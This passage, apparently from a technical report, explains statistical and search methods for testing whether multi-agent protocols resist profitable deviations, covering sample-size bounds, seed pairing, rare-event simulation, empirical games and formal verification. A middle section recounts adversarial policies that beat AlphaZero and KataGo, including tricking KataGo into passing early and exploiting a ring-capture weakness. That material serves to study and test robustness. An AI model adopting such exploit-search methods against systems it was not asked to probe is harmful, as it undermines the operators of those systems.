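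The formula is conservative because it bounds each payoff separately, while the verdict depends only on differences between payoffs. Two independent estimates are unlikely to be wrong by the full η in opposite directions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference halves the number of runs required for 100 deviations, to about 29,900 per policy. As in the wireless test, a longer list of deviations doesn't make a false pass more likely. The list's length matters only for the verdict that a deviation is profitable, since any of 100 harmless deviations could look profitable by chance.

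Many deviations lose so much that relatively few runs are enough to rule them out. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, propose "progressive sampling with pruning", which runs a small batch of simulations on everything, drops whatever the data have already settled and runs a larger batch on the rest. They used it to find equilibria, and in their experiments it could match or improve on the error rates of uniform sampling with far less data. A compliance test could use the same method to drop any deviation once the data show that it gains less than epsilon. Constant overuse loses 0.70 at d = 0.5, so about 3,000 runs per policy would rule it out at a tolerance of 0.2. The count would be somewhat higher in practice because each round needs its own share of alpha.

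### Returns that vary less than they could

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the returns are 2 and half are 8, giving a variance of 9. In the shared service at d = 0.2, the returns from constant overuse have a variance of only about 0.52, and those from universal compliance have none, because every run returns 6.

Bennett's inequality takes advantage of this. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, show that it is enough to take

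n = 2 ln(2K/α) × [c/(3η) + v/η²] runs per policy,

where v is the largest variance of any policy's returns. The term with v dominates when η is small. The term with c remains even if v is close to zero, as protection against extreme returns that are possible but rare.

An analyst rarely knows v in advance. Cousins and colleagues therefore also derive a bound that uses the sample variance and adds a margin in case that is lower than the true variance. The table applies all three bounds to the shared service, assuming that no policy has a variance above 0.52.

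| Bound | Runs per policy, one deviation | Runs per policy, 100 deviations | Total, 100 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 31,600 | 59,800 | 6.04 million |
| Bennett, known variance | 2,200 | 4,100 | 0.41 million |
| Variance estimated from the runs | 3,900 | 7,200 | 0.72 million |

When the variance of returns is near its maximum, the bound that uses an estimated variance is looser than Hoeffding's, so it doesn't reduce the number of simulation runs needed.

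Budde and colleagues recommend another method when the number of runs is fixed. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to bound the error in the whole distribution of returns, then calculates the highest and lowest averages consistent with those bounds. The interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. The method helps most when the assumed maximum return is far above any return that occurs.

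### Why the best deviation looks better than it is

Suppose 100 deviations all earn exactly as much as complying. Their estimated returns will still differ by chance, and the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high. The standard error is the typical sampling error of an average, equal to the standard deviation of the returns divided by √n, where n is the number of runs per policy. With 100 runs and a standard deviation of 0.72, as for constant overuse, it is 0.072, so the best deviation would appear to gain about 0.18.

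*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for decisions in general. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an average error of 0.85 standard deviations for the best of only three equal options and about two standard deviations for the best of 30.

Run counts based on the union bound already allow for choosing the best deviation after the fact, because they keep all the estimates within η at once. An analyst goes wrong by judging the best of 100 candidates as if it had been the only one tested, or by reporting its measured gain as the amount an agent would really earn. Fresh runs solve both problems, as in the second phase of the wireless test.

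*Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for this bias in randomised experiments, notes that splitting a fixed data set widens the confidence interval and may lead the analyst to select the wrong winner, because each step uses only half the data. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision. An analyst with a simulator can run more simulations instead. Screening 101 policies with 1,000 runs each, and then giving the winner and compliance 31,600 fresh runs each, takes about 164,000 runs instead of 6 million.

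This shortcut can show that a deviation is profitable, but it cannot establish that none is. If the winner gains nothing, one of the other 99 may still be profitable and have scored poorly in the screening by chance. A protocol can pass only after every deviation on the list has had enough runs.

Fresh runs also don't correct errors in the simulator itself. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which analysts choose a policy using a model fitted to past data. The estimated improvement can be too high by any amount, even though the model is accurate and well calibrated, the data come from a randomised trial, and the analysts split their sample. A search for deviations in a fitted simulator runs the same risk, because it favours policies that score well due to errors in the fit, and new runs of that simulator repeat the errors.

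### Giving both policies the same luck

Part of the difference between a complier's average return and a deviator's comes from luck, such as a burst of heavy demand. A simulator generates its random events from a starting number called a seed. If the analyst runs both policies with the same seeds, both can face the same bursts, whose effects largely cancel when the analyst subtracts one return from the other.

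For n seeds, the variance of the estimated gain is

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two policies' returns and ρ is the correlation between returns with the same seed. With independent seeds, ρ is zero. If the standard deviations are equal, sharing seeds makes each run worth 1/(1 − ρ) independent runs, or ten at a correlation of 0.9.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households whose government learned its tax policy, with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality. The paired 95 per cent interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as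 independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves open whether inequality fell. Sharma compared government policies rather than deviations by a single agent, but the same calculation applies to both.

Pairing runs would not help with the shared service, because universal compliance returns 6 in every run and so the two policies have no random variation in common. If the two policies' returns are negatively correlated, pairing makes the estimate less precise. Pairing can also fail because of how the simulation is programmed. If a deviator uses one extra random number early in a run, every later event may shift, and the two runs stop matching even with the same seed. Giving each source of chance its own sequence of random numbers avoids this.

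The earlier run counts still hold with shared seeds. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that their bound requires independent draws of the random conditions but allows all the payoffs to depend on the same draw. Sharing seeds helps only with a bound that uses the variance of the differences, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only their range.

Analysts can also correct for luck after a run. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* describes a supply-chain game in which one run took seven hours of processor time and returns depended heavily on consumer demand. Researchers estimated how returns varied with demand, then adjusted each result for the demand in that run. This method, known as control variates, reduced the amount of simulation they needed by up to half.

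### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

All these counts fix the number of runs in advance. Wald's sequential test, which statistical model checkers use to test probabilities, can often finish with fewer runs. To apply it to a deviation, the analyst chooses an indifference zone, say from a gain of 0 to a gain of epsilon. After each pair of runs, the test calculates how many times more probable the data would be if the gain were epsilon than if it were 0. If both error probabilities are set at 5 per cent, the test stops when this ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19.

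The test takes on average about half as many runs as a fixed-size test with the same error rates if the measured differences follow a normal curve and the true gain is at either edge of the zone. It needs even fewer runs when the gain is well outside the zone. Inside the zone, where either answer is acceptable, a protocol that the three-way test would leave undecided may pass or fail by chance, so the width of the zone should be reported with the verdict.

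Wald's limits can be checked after every run. An analyst who does the same with an ordinary confidence interval, adding runs until it looks narrow enough, loses the stated guarantee. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain this problem in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* and instead use confidence sequences, which remain valid at every check. The mistake is common in software. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that estimate a probability to a precision the user requests, and only two used a sound method by default.

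### Payoffs that almost never occur

A breach might raise an agent's payoff by 0.2 in almost every run but lead, once in 1,000 runs, to a ban that lowers it by 300. The agent therefore loses 0.1 on average by committing the breach. But there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 runs include no ban, in which case the analyst would measure a gain of 0.2 with no variation between runs.

Budde and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small model in which a rare outcome accounts for most of the expected reward. When that outcome occurred about once in 1,000 runs, textbook 95 per cent intervals computed from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time, which is also the chance that 500 runs include the outcome at least once.

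Hoeffding's inequality remains valid if the analyst includes the ban in the range, but with c at 300 it requires about 79 million runs per policy. Bennett's requires about 333,000 if the variance is known. If rewards cannot be negative but have no upper limit, simulation alone cannot give an upper bound on the average. Budde and colleagues show how to obtain a valid lower bound even then, which could prove that an agent gains by deviating. Proving that it doesn't gain would require an upper bound.

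Estimating the probability of a rare event can take fewer runs than this if the event happens in stages. Suppose the operator bans an agent only after three detections in succession, each with probability 0.1. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) describes importance splitting, which divides the event into levels and estimates the probability of reaching each level from the one before. The analyst starts 1,000 runs and saves the states of the roughly 100 that reach a first detection. The analyst then starts another 1,000 runs from those states, saves the roughly 100 that reach a second detection, and repeats the process for the third. Multiplying the three proportions gives an estimated ban probability of about 0.001.

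These 3,000 partial runs estimate the probability of a ban with a standard error of about 16 per cent of its value. With 3,000 ordinary runs, the analyst would expect three bans and a standard error of about 58 per cent. The analyst then multiplies the probability by the loss from a ban and combines the result with the average return from runs without one.

This version, with a fixed number of runs at each level, is called Fixed Effort. In an alternative called RESTART, a run splits into copies when it reaches a higher level, and copies that fall back merge again. Both need an importance function, which scores each state by how close it is to the rare event. A poor function wastes most of the effort, and *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls finding a good one a well-known and difficult task. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance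 Splitting* (2026) describes an automatic approach that works backwards from the event and counts the transitions needed to reach it. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) also uses the current values of the model's timers, since the same state can be close to failure or far from it depending on how long a component has been running.

Splitting needs a simulator that can save a run partway through and restart it from that point. The analyst must also know which rare event to look for, so splitting does not help with a penalty or windfall that nobody has thought of.

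### Finding equilibria in an estimated game

A compliance test starts from one protocol. Researchers who don't have a protocol to test can instead estimate the payoffs for every strategy profile, which is a combination of one policy per agent. They can then search the resulting table, called an empirical game, for equilibria as if it were the true game.

Small payoff errors can create equilibria in the table or remove them. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues proved how far this can go when every payoff in the table is within η of the true one, a condition they call uniform approximation:

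- every Nash equilibrium of the true game is a 2η-Nash equilibrium of the empirical game;
- every 2η-Nash equilibrium of the empirical game is a 4η-Nash equilibrium of the true game.

The proof uses the same step as the three-way verdict. In a true equilibrium no deviation gains anything, so none can appear to gain more than 2η in the table. If no deviation gains more than 2η in the table, none can truly gain more than 4η. The result also covers agents that randomise over the listed policies, because their payoffs are weighted averages of table entries and so are also off by at most η. Cousins and colleagues derive the theorem from the more general fact that changing every payoff by at most η changes regret by at most 2η.

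A researcher should list every profile whose measured regret is at most 2η. The list will contain all the true equilibria, and any false entry will still be a 4η-Nash equilibrium. Listing only the exact equilibria of the table could miss true ones.

Estimating the whole game takes many more runs than testing a single protocol. Two agents with 101 policies each have 10,201 profiles and 20,402 payoffs. With the same range, precision and alpha as before, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 98,000 runs per profile, or about a billion in total. Symmetry between the agents would roughly halve this. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues also derive a bound that avoids the union bound by using Rademacher averages, which measure how closely a whole set of payoffs can match random noise. By their calculation, at an error probability of 0.1, this bound can be tighter than Hoeffding's only when there are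 at least 50 million payoffs.

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* reports an experiment on how the number of runs affects false equilibria, using 100 random auction games with three bidders, four goods and three bidding strategies, which gives 27 profiles per game. The researchers estimated each game from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 runs per profile and recorded which profiles qualified as approximate equilibria. They took the equilibria found with 10,000 runs as the true ones. At 100 runs many of the equilibria were false, and their number fell steadily as the runs increased. Some of this fall comes from the tolerance, which the researchers set according to the sampling error. The tolerance is therefore wide when there are few runs, and profiles with substantial regret qualify even if their payoffs happen to be estimated well.

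These guarantees can be far more pessimistic than the actual error. In a smaller auction from the same survey, with two bidders, two strategies and 20 runs per profile, the theory guaranteed only that the estimated payoffs were within about 5.63 of the true ones, which was too loose to be useful. Yet the equilibrium of the estimated game had a true regret of 0.01. The researchers also tried bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the existing runs, rebuilds the game and records how much the regret varies. This put the regret below 0.72 with 95 per cent confidence. But bootstrapping offers no guarantee, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when returns are skewed or include outliers. For example, if the original runs contain no ban, the resampled games will not contain one.

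## How are profitable deviations searched for?

A simulation can measure the gain from a deviation only after a person or program has proposed it. In the Aloha tests, the proposed deviations were a list of 100 settings. An agent in a stochastic game can react differently to every state, so there are usually far too many policies to list. With two possible actions in each of 32 states, there are about 4.3 billion policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in a given state. Analysts therefore have to search for profitable deviations, and their conclusion about a protocol depends on how well they search.

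### What a failed search shows

If a search by any method finds a policy that earns an agent more than complying, and new simulation runs confirm the gain, the protocol is not a Nash equilibrium. If the search finds no such policy, the protocol may be stable or the search may have missed a profitable deviation. The largest confirmed gain is therefore a lower bound on the agent's regret, and an upper bound requires a proof that covers every deviation.

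Sampling policies at random cannot close this gap, because an analyst would need to know how likely the sampler is to draw an optimal policy, and working that out essentially means solving the original problem (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*).

A random search that finds no profitable deviation can show that such deviations are probably rare, but not that none exist. If a fraction q of all policies are profitable, m independent random draws miss every one of them with probability (1 − q)^m. After 3,000 draws without a success, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that q is below 0.1 per cent, provided that each policy was simulated enough times to detect a gain. Agents that optimise may still find a profitable deviation, because they don't choose policies at random and need only one that is profitable.

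### Grids and random policies

The simplest method is a grid search. The analyst picks a few numerical settings, such as a waiting time and a retry limit, and simulates every combination of chosen values. Wellman and colleagues searched the settings of their routing protocol in a similar way. The results are easy to interpret, and with enough runs the test covers the whole grid. But ten values for each of six settings already make a million combinations. The search is also limited to variations on a rule that the analyst wrote.

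Lightweight strategy sampling, which D'Argenio and colleagues use, needs no such rule. It stores each policy as a whole number. When a run reaches a state in which the agent has k options, the tool combines the policy's number with a description of the state and applies a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled but repeatable number. The remainder when this number is divided by k determines which option the agent takes. The same policy number always gives the same action in the same state, so nobody has to write the policy out. If the input also includes the agent's history, the policy can react to past events.

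The method needs no more memory for a model with billions of states than for a small one. Its weakness is that neighbouring numbers produce unrelated policies, so finding a good policy does not help to find a better one. Suppose a deviation is profitable only if the agent picks the right one of two actions in each of ten states. One random policy in 1,024 gets all ten right, and a sample of 3,333 policies has a 96 per cent chance of including one. If the agent has to be right in 20 states, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent.

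D'Argenio and colleagues tested the method on 40 cases built from 15 models of a single decision-maker with several goals, such as saving fuel and collecting treasure. They were looking for the best trade-offs between goals, but a deviator facing fixed opponents has the same kind of decision problem. For most versions of the method, it worked better to test many policies roughly and drop the poor ones, starting with 3,333 policies and 30 runs each, than to measure fewer policies precisely, starting with 100 policies and 1,000 runs each. Changing only the random seed could also change the results considerably.

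One model on which the sampler failed is "breakable bottles", in which a person carries bottles from one place to another and, when carrying more than one, has a 10 per cent chance of dropping a bottle at each move. One of the optimal policies is to carry a single bottle each time, but the sampler rarely found anything close to this obvious policy. A hash function picks the action separately in each state, so it seldom picks the cautious action in all of them. In the largest version of the model, the worst point of the computed trade-off was off by a factor of between 44 and 117. A grid of simple rules would have included the missing policy, which is a good reason to use both methods.

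### Learning a best response

Reinforcement learning uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. The analyst freezes the other agents' policies and trains the deviator's policy to earn as much as possible.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, turned this idea into a general test for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Exploitability measures how much a perfect opponent could win from a given policy. Calculating it exactly was barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and impossible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. Poker researchers instead used local best response, a method that looks a short way ahead and values hands with a handwritten rule. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network so that the method could work in other games.

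Their algorithm, approximate best response, chooses each move as follows:

1. It draws a possible full state of the game, including the opponent's hidden cards, using the probabilities implied by the opponent's policy and by what the deviator has seen.
2. It simulates play from that state. The frozen policy supplies the opponent's moves, and where the simulation stops early, the network estimates the final payoff.
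3. It repeats these steps, 800 times per move in the poker experiments, and then chooses a move according to how often the simulations selected it.

The algorithm then trains the network on the results of completed games to predict payoffs and to suggest the moves the search preferred. Better predictions make the next search stronger. The algorithm samples the opponent's cards rather than reading the real ones, because a deviator who saw them would win more than any real player could. A protocol test needs the same restriction, so the deviator may know the other agents' policies but must not act on information that only they can observe.

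Papers define exploitability in different ways. Timbers and colleagues average the two players' gains from best responses, while *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) sums the gains for any number of players. The relevant measure for a protocol is the largest individual gain, which can be higher than the average. If two players gain 0.1 on average, one may gain 0.2 and the other nothing.

### How much of the gain does learning find?

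Timbers and colleagues first tested their algorithm on cases where they knew the right answer. The table gives the players' combined gain from exact best responses and the gain that each search found. Liar's dice and Leduc poker are small games. The hold'em game is large, but the opponents' policies are so crude that the researchers could still calculate the exact gain. The "trained" policies come from a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All the approximate best response results use a neural network.

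| Game | Frozen policy | Exact gain | Approximate best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 (94%) | – |
| Liar's dice | Trained | 1.58 | 1.53 (97%) | – |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 (86%) | – |
| Leduc poker | Trained | 4.78 | 4.46 (93%) | – |
| Texas hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (99.7%) |
| Texas hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99%) |
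| Texas hold'em | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 (99%) | 5.69 (65%) |

Against the player who always calls, the learned search missed almost a third of the available gain. The older method found nearly all of it because its handwritten rule happens to assume an opponent who always calls. Against random play, the learned search did better because winning the most requires planning several steps ahead. Running both searches and keeping the better result would have found at least 98 per cent of the gain in all three cases.

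Even a strong opponent can miss most of the available gain, so playing against one doesn't replace a search. Timbers and colleagues also tested the trained Leduc player against a policy very close to equilibrium, which won only about 30 per cent of what was available. Equilibrium policies are hard to exploit, but they don't necessarily take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

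Learning is also slow. In Leduc poker, the approximate method took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation took 30 microseconds. The analyst should use an exact calculation when the model is small enough.

### Strong players with large weaknesses

Timbers and colleagues then attacked their own copy of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Their search learned to beat AlphaZero at Go however many simulations AlphaZero used per move, but took longer when AlphaZero used more. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full and then won when both sides passed. AlphaZero predicted a win for itself until the very end. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a later version of Timbers and colleagues' work, the attacker won 90 per cent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent when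 AlphaZero examined 800 positions per move.

The same method failed in chess once AlphaZero had trained for long enough. Timbers and colleagues believe the attacker never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The finished program could not beat the conventional chess program Stockfish above level 5, so the search probably missed better ways to play against it. The failure is therefore not evidence that AlphaZero was hard to exploit.

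Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker started from random play and first faced early, weaker versions of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched further ahead. The attacker could only place stones and pass, like any other player, but it could consult KataGo's network to predict the replies.

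The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training it took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result, and trained a second attacker. This one found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a large ring-shaped group of stones.

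| KataGo's setting | Positions examined per move | Second attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | None | 100% (1,048 of 1,048) |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% (1,007 of 1,052) |
| Without the passing rule | 10 million | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Their second attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo's training took more than 15,000 V100 days, so the second attack may have taken up to about 2,100, a hundred times as many as the first. An analyst who had fixed the passing problem and then searched again with the original amount of computation might have found nothing.

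These win rates give the deviation gains directly. Two copies of the same program each win about half their games, so if a win is worth 1, a player who switches from KataGo to a policy that beats it 97 per cent of the time gains about 0.47, out of a possible 0.5. Yet the attackers lose to amateurs, so nobody could have recognised them as a threat from a ranking based on ordinary matches.

Idealised versions of self-play, the training method behind AlphaZero and KataGo, converge to a Nash equilibrium. In practice, self-play removes the weaknesses that the program's own play tends to expose, and neither of the attackers' strategies resembles that play. A follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), measures playing strength and resistance to attack separately. Its researchers replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, which past work on image recognition had found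 to be modestly more robust. They trained it to a superhuman level, and accepted that it was weaker than the usual network at the same search budget because robustness was their main measure.

The result can also depend on how accurately the deviator predicts the other agents' moves. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the first attacker won 15 per cent of games if it assumed that KataGo would play without search, and 88 per cent if it simulated KataGo's search exactly. An analyst who tested only the first assumption would have concluded that a very small amount of search removed most of KataGo's vulnerability to the attack.

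### Searching in large populations

When many agents share a system, training a best response for each one is usually impractical. Two papers from 2026 describe different shortcuts.

Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, train a common policy for up to 10,000 agents. Because the agents within a group are alike, one deviator can represent them all. The researchers keep every other agent's policy fixed and find three best responses. Two come from the reinforcement learning algorithms REINFORCE and PPO, which make actions more likely if high payoffs followed them. The third always picks the action with the highest estimated long-run value. All three use 50,000 training runs. The researchers then average payoffs over 1,000 evaluation runs and report the largest gain as a lower bound on what a deviator could gain.

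The second and third methods recovered at least 97 per cent of the gain that REINFORCE found in two environments, and at least 94 per cent in a team combat game called Battle. Li and colleagues call the resulting bound tight. The agreement suggests that none of the three methods failed to train, but they could all have missed a weakness like the second one in KataGo.

It is also hard to judge how large the reported gains are. The researchers divide each gain by rH/(1 − g), where r is the largest possible reward, H is the number of steps the policy plans ahead and g is the discount factor. With 10,000 agents, the result was below 0.02 in two environments and below 0.05 in Battle, where the deviator was a whole team. But a discounted payoff lies between −r/(1 − g) and r/(1 − g), so no deviation can gain more than 2r/(1 − g), and the reported fraction can't exceed 2/H. In Battle, H is 100, so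 the maximum is 0.02. If the researchers calculated payoffs as they define them, any policy would have scored below 0.05. Reporting the gain next to the payoff from complying would avoid this problem.

Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, study up to 1,000 agents on a social network. Each agent guesses whether a hidden value is 0 or 1 and earns rewards for being right and for agreeing with its neighbours. To test for equilibrium, the researchers froze the trained population and retrained one randomly chosen agent from scratch, repeating this separately for three agents. When the rewards put more weight on being right, retraining raised the average payoff by up to 20 per cent, so the stable policies that training had settled on were not a Nash equilibrium.

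Testing three agents was enough to show that a profitable deviation exists, because one confirmed gain proves it, but it would not have been enough to show that none exists. The agents differ in their position in the network and can follow different policies, so some may have much more to gain than others. If one agent in ten had a profitable deviation, three random picks would miss all of them 73 per cent of the time. It would take 29 picks to bring that chance below 5 per cent, assuming that retraining always finds the deviation. An average also understates the worst case, because if the average gain is 20 per cent, some agents may have gained considerably more.

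### Measuring the search with planted deviations

Timbers and colleagues knew the exact answer, so they could calculate that their search found 69 per cent of the gain. An analyst with a large simulator can do a similar check by planting a deviation, which means changing the simulator so that breaking the protocol yields a known gain. The analyst then runs the search without giving it any hint about the change.

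The shared service is a convenient example. At a detection probability of 0.5, no deviation pays. Suppose the analyst now adds a flaw to the detector: after an agent has complied for k steps in a row, the detector ignores its next action. An agent can then comply for k steps, overuse the service once without risk and start again. It earns an extra 0.2 once in every k + 1 steps, so its gain is

0.2 × 0.9^k / (1 − 0.9^(k+1)).

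This is 0.95 for k = 1, 0.42 for k = 3 and 0.12 for k = 9. Larger values of k make the flaw less profitable and also harder to find. A learner that starts by choosing at random between complying and overusing will complete nine compliant steps in only one attempt out of 512. A policy that reads only the state of the service can't learn the pattern, because the agent has to remember its own recent actions. If a search finds the flaw at k = 3 but not at k = 9, the analyst knows that the search can miss flaws that require nine compliant steps, so a negative result doesn't rule them out.

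Repeating the exercise with different flaws and random seeds gives an estimate of the search's power, the probability that it finds a deviation of a given kind. If the search succeeds in all 20 of 20 independent trials, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that its power is at least 86 per cent. If it fails in two of them, this lower bound drops to 72 per cent. These estimates apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and nobody would have thought to plant KataGo's weakness involving ring-shaped groups before an attacker found it.

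A planted flaw may also allow other deviations that gain more than the planted one. If a search finds one of these, the analyst should count that as a success.

### A search procedure

The following steps combine these methods into a procedure for testing a protocol:

1. Decide what a deviator can observe, remember and do. Include actions that the protocol forbids but the system allows, such as transmitting without waiting.
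2. Plant deviations of several sizes and kinds, and adjust the search until it finds most of those large enough to matter. Do this before testing the real protocol, so that the result cannot influence when the tuning stops.
3. Search the unmodified simulator with a grid of simple rules, a large sample of random policies and at least two learning algorithms. Use several seeds for each, and start some learners from the compliant policy and others from scratch. If a learner never does better than complying, train it first against an easier version of the system.
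4. If the agents differ, repeat the search for agents in different positions, and record the largest gain as well as the average.
5. Freeze the best policy and compare it with compliance on fresh runs, because the search selected it from many candidates.
6. Check that the gain would exist in the real system. The attack on AlphaZero depended on computer scoring, which counts stones that human players would have removed as dead.
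7. After any change to the protocol, run the whole search again.

As a first check in step 7, testing saved deviations from earlier searches takes little compute, but it can't replace a new search. Martin and Sandholm note that a small change in one player's strategy can completely change another's best response. In their example, two players choose numbers x and y, and the payoff is their product. When x moves from just above zero to just below it, the best choice of y jumps from one extreme to the other. A modified protocol may therefore make every saved deviation unprofitable and still allow a new one that gains as much as the old ones did.

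The final report should state the largest confirmed gain, the computing budget and the results on planted deviations. The budget matters even when the search succeeds, because it indicates how hard the deviation is to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a chess program with one obscure weakness and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable in the formal sense, but the first takes far more effort to beat. Some agents may never discover a deviation that takes 2,000 processor-days to find, but this protection disappears once someone publishes the method. Human experts learned the second attack on KataGo and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

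## When can it be proved that no deviation pays?

An analyst who knows the game's transition probabilities and can list its states needs little computation to prove that a protocol is stable against every deviation. The proof takes far more computation if the analyst has to estimate those probabilities from simulated runs.

### Solving a known game

PRISM-games extends the model checker PRISM to games. It requires a complete model, with every state, action, transition probability and reward. For a game with a fixed number of steps, it works backwards from the last step. It solves each state there as a one-shot game, uses the results as payoffs for the step before, and continues to the start. For a game with no fixed end, it repeats the calculation until the values settle. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the tool looks for the one with the highest combined payoff. He and Parker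 warn that solvers of this kind can need time exponential in the size of the model.

Testing a given protocol is much easier than finding an equilibrium, because it involves only one decision-maker. In a game with 1,000 states, 20 steps and two agents with four actions each, the analyst needs 80,000 values, one for each of the deviator's actions in each state at each step. Each value is an average over at most 1,000 next states, so the whole test takes about 80 million multiplications. An ordinary computer does that in under a second, and the result covers every policy the deviator could follow.

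As in classical model checking, the number of states limits what can be proved. If ten agents follow protocols with ten memory states each, there are 10 billion combinations of memory states alone.

### Why the stricter standard can be easier to check

Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, studied how the difficulty of the test grows with the length of the game's description. In their games, play lasts a fixed number of steps, each agent wants to reach one of its goal states, and each policy is a machine with finite memory. They proved that checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it can be done in exponential time but not in polynomial time. Checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard, is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory,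 though possibly in exponential time. It is therefore easier than checking for a Nash equilibrium, unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

Showing that a protocol is not a Nash equilibrium can require changing an agent's actions in several states at once. Suppose an agent's goal is behind a door with a four-digit code, and the protocol requires the agent to leave the lock alone. The analyst has to find a deviation that enters all four digits correctly, because changing the agent's action in only one, two or three states gains nothing. A single change is enough to show that the protocol is not subgame-perfect. In the state where three correct digits have already been entered, entering the fourth raises the agent's chance of success from 0 to 1.

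Rajasekaran and Vardi proved that there is always a fault like this when subgame perfection fails. Working backwards from the end of the game, the analyst reaches a state where the agent could do better. Play after that state is already optimal, so changing the action there is enough. An algorithm can therefore guess a state and an action, then compare the agent's chances with and without the change, so it doesn't need to store a complete alternative policy.

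Such a fault doesn't show whether the protocol is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the third digit registers only if a second agent holds down a button, which the protocol forbids. A lone deviator can't open the door, so the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, yet the fault after the third digit remains. Testing for a Nash equilibrium requires computing the best response from the start of the game, which in the worst case is as hard as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium from scratch.

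The running time is exponential because a short description can define a very large game. A horizon of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write down, and a few small machines can have a huge number of joint memory states. If the analyst can list every combination of state, memory and step, both tests take time polynomial in the length of that list.

One-step changes also give an upper bound on regret. Let e be the most that an agent can gain, from any state, by changing one action and then complying. The gain from any deviation is the expected discounted sum of the one-step gains along its path. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is therefore at most e / (1 − 0.9), or 10e. In the shared service at d = 0.2, a single lapse gains 0.069, so no policy can gain more than 0.69. The true maximum is 0.52. At d = 0.5, a single lapse loses 0.13, which proves that no deviation gains anything.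 This method requires accurate values for every state a deviator could reach, including states that compliant runs never visit.

### Unknown probabilities and punishment games

A simulator may produce runs without revealing the probabilities behind them. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, developed an algorithm called VerifyNash for this case. An agent's payoff is its probability of meeting a stated goal, such as crossing a junction before another car without a collision. The algorithm has three steps:

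1. Starting from the initial state, it tries every joint action many times in each state it discovers, and estimates the transition probabilities from the results.
2. For each agent, it builds a "punishment game" in the estimated model. The agent tries to maximise its payoff. The others follow the protocol until the agent breaks it, and from then on do whatever lowers the agent's payoff most.
3. It solves each punishment game by working backwards. It accepts the protocol if no agent's payoff there exceeds its payoff from complying by more than ε − η, where η is the guaranteed accuracy of the solution.

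In one of their examples, a black car travels south through a junction while three cars travel west. Under one plan, the black car waits until all three westbound cars have crossed. But the leading westbound car has to stay a car length ahead of the two behind it, and the black car can slip into the gap. The other cars can't stop it, so VerifyNash rejects the plan.

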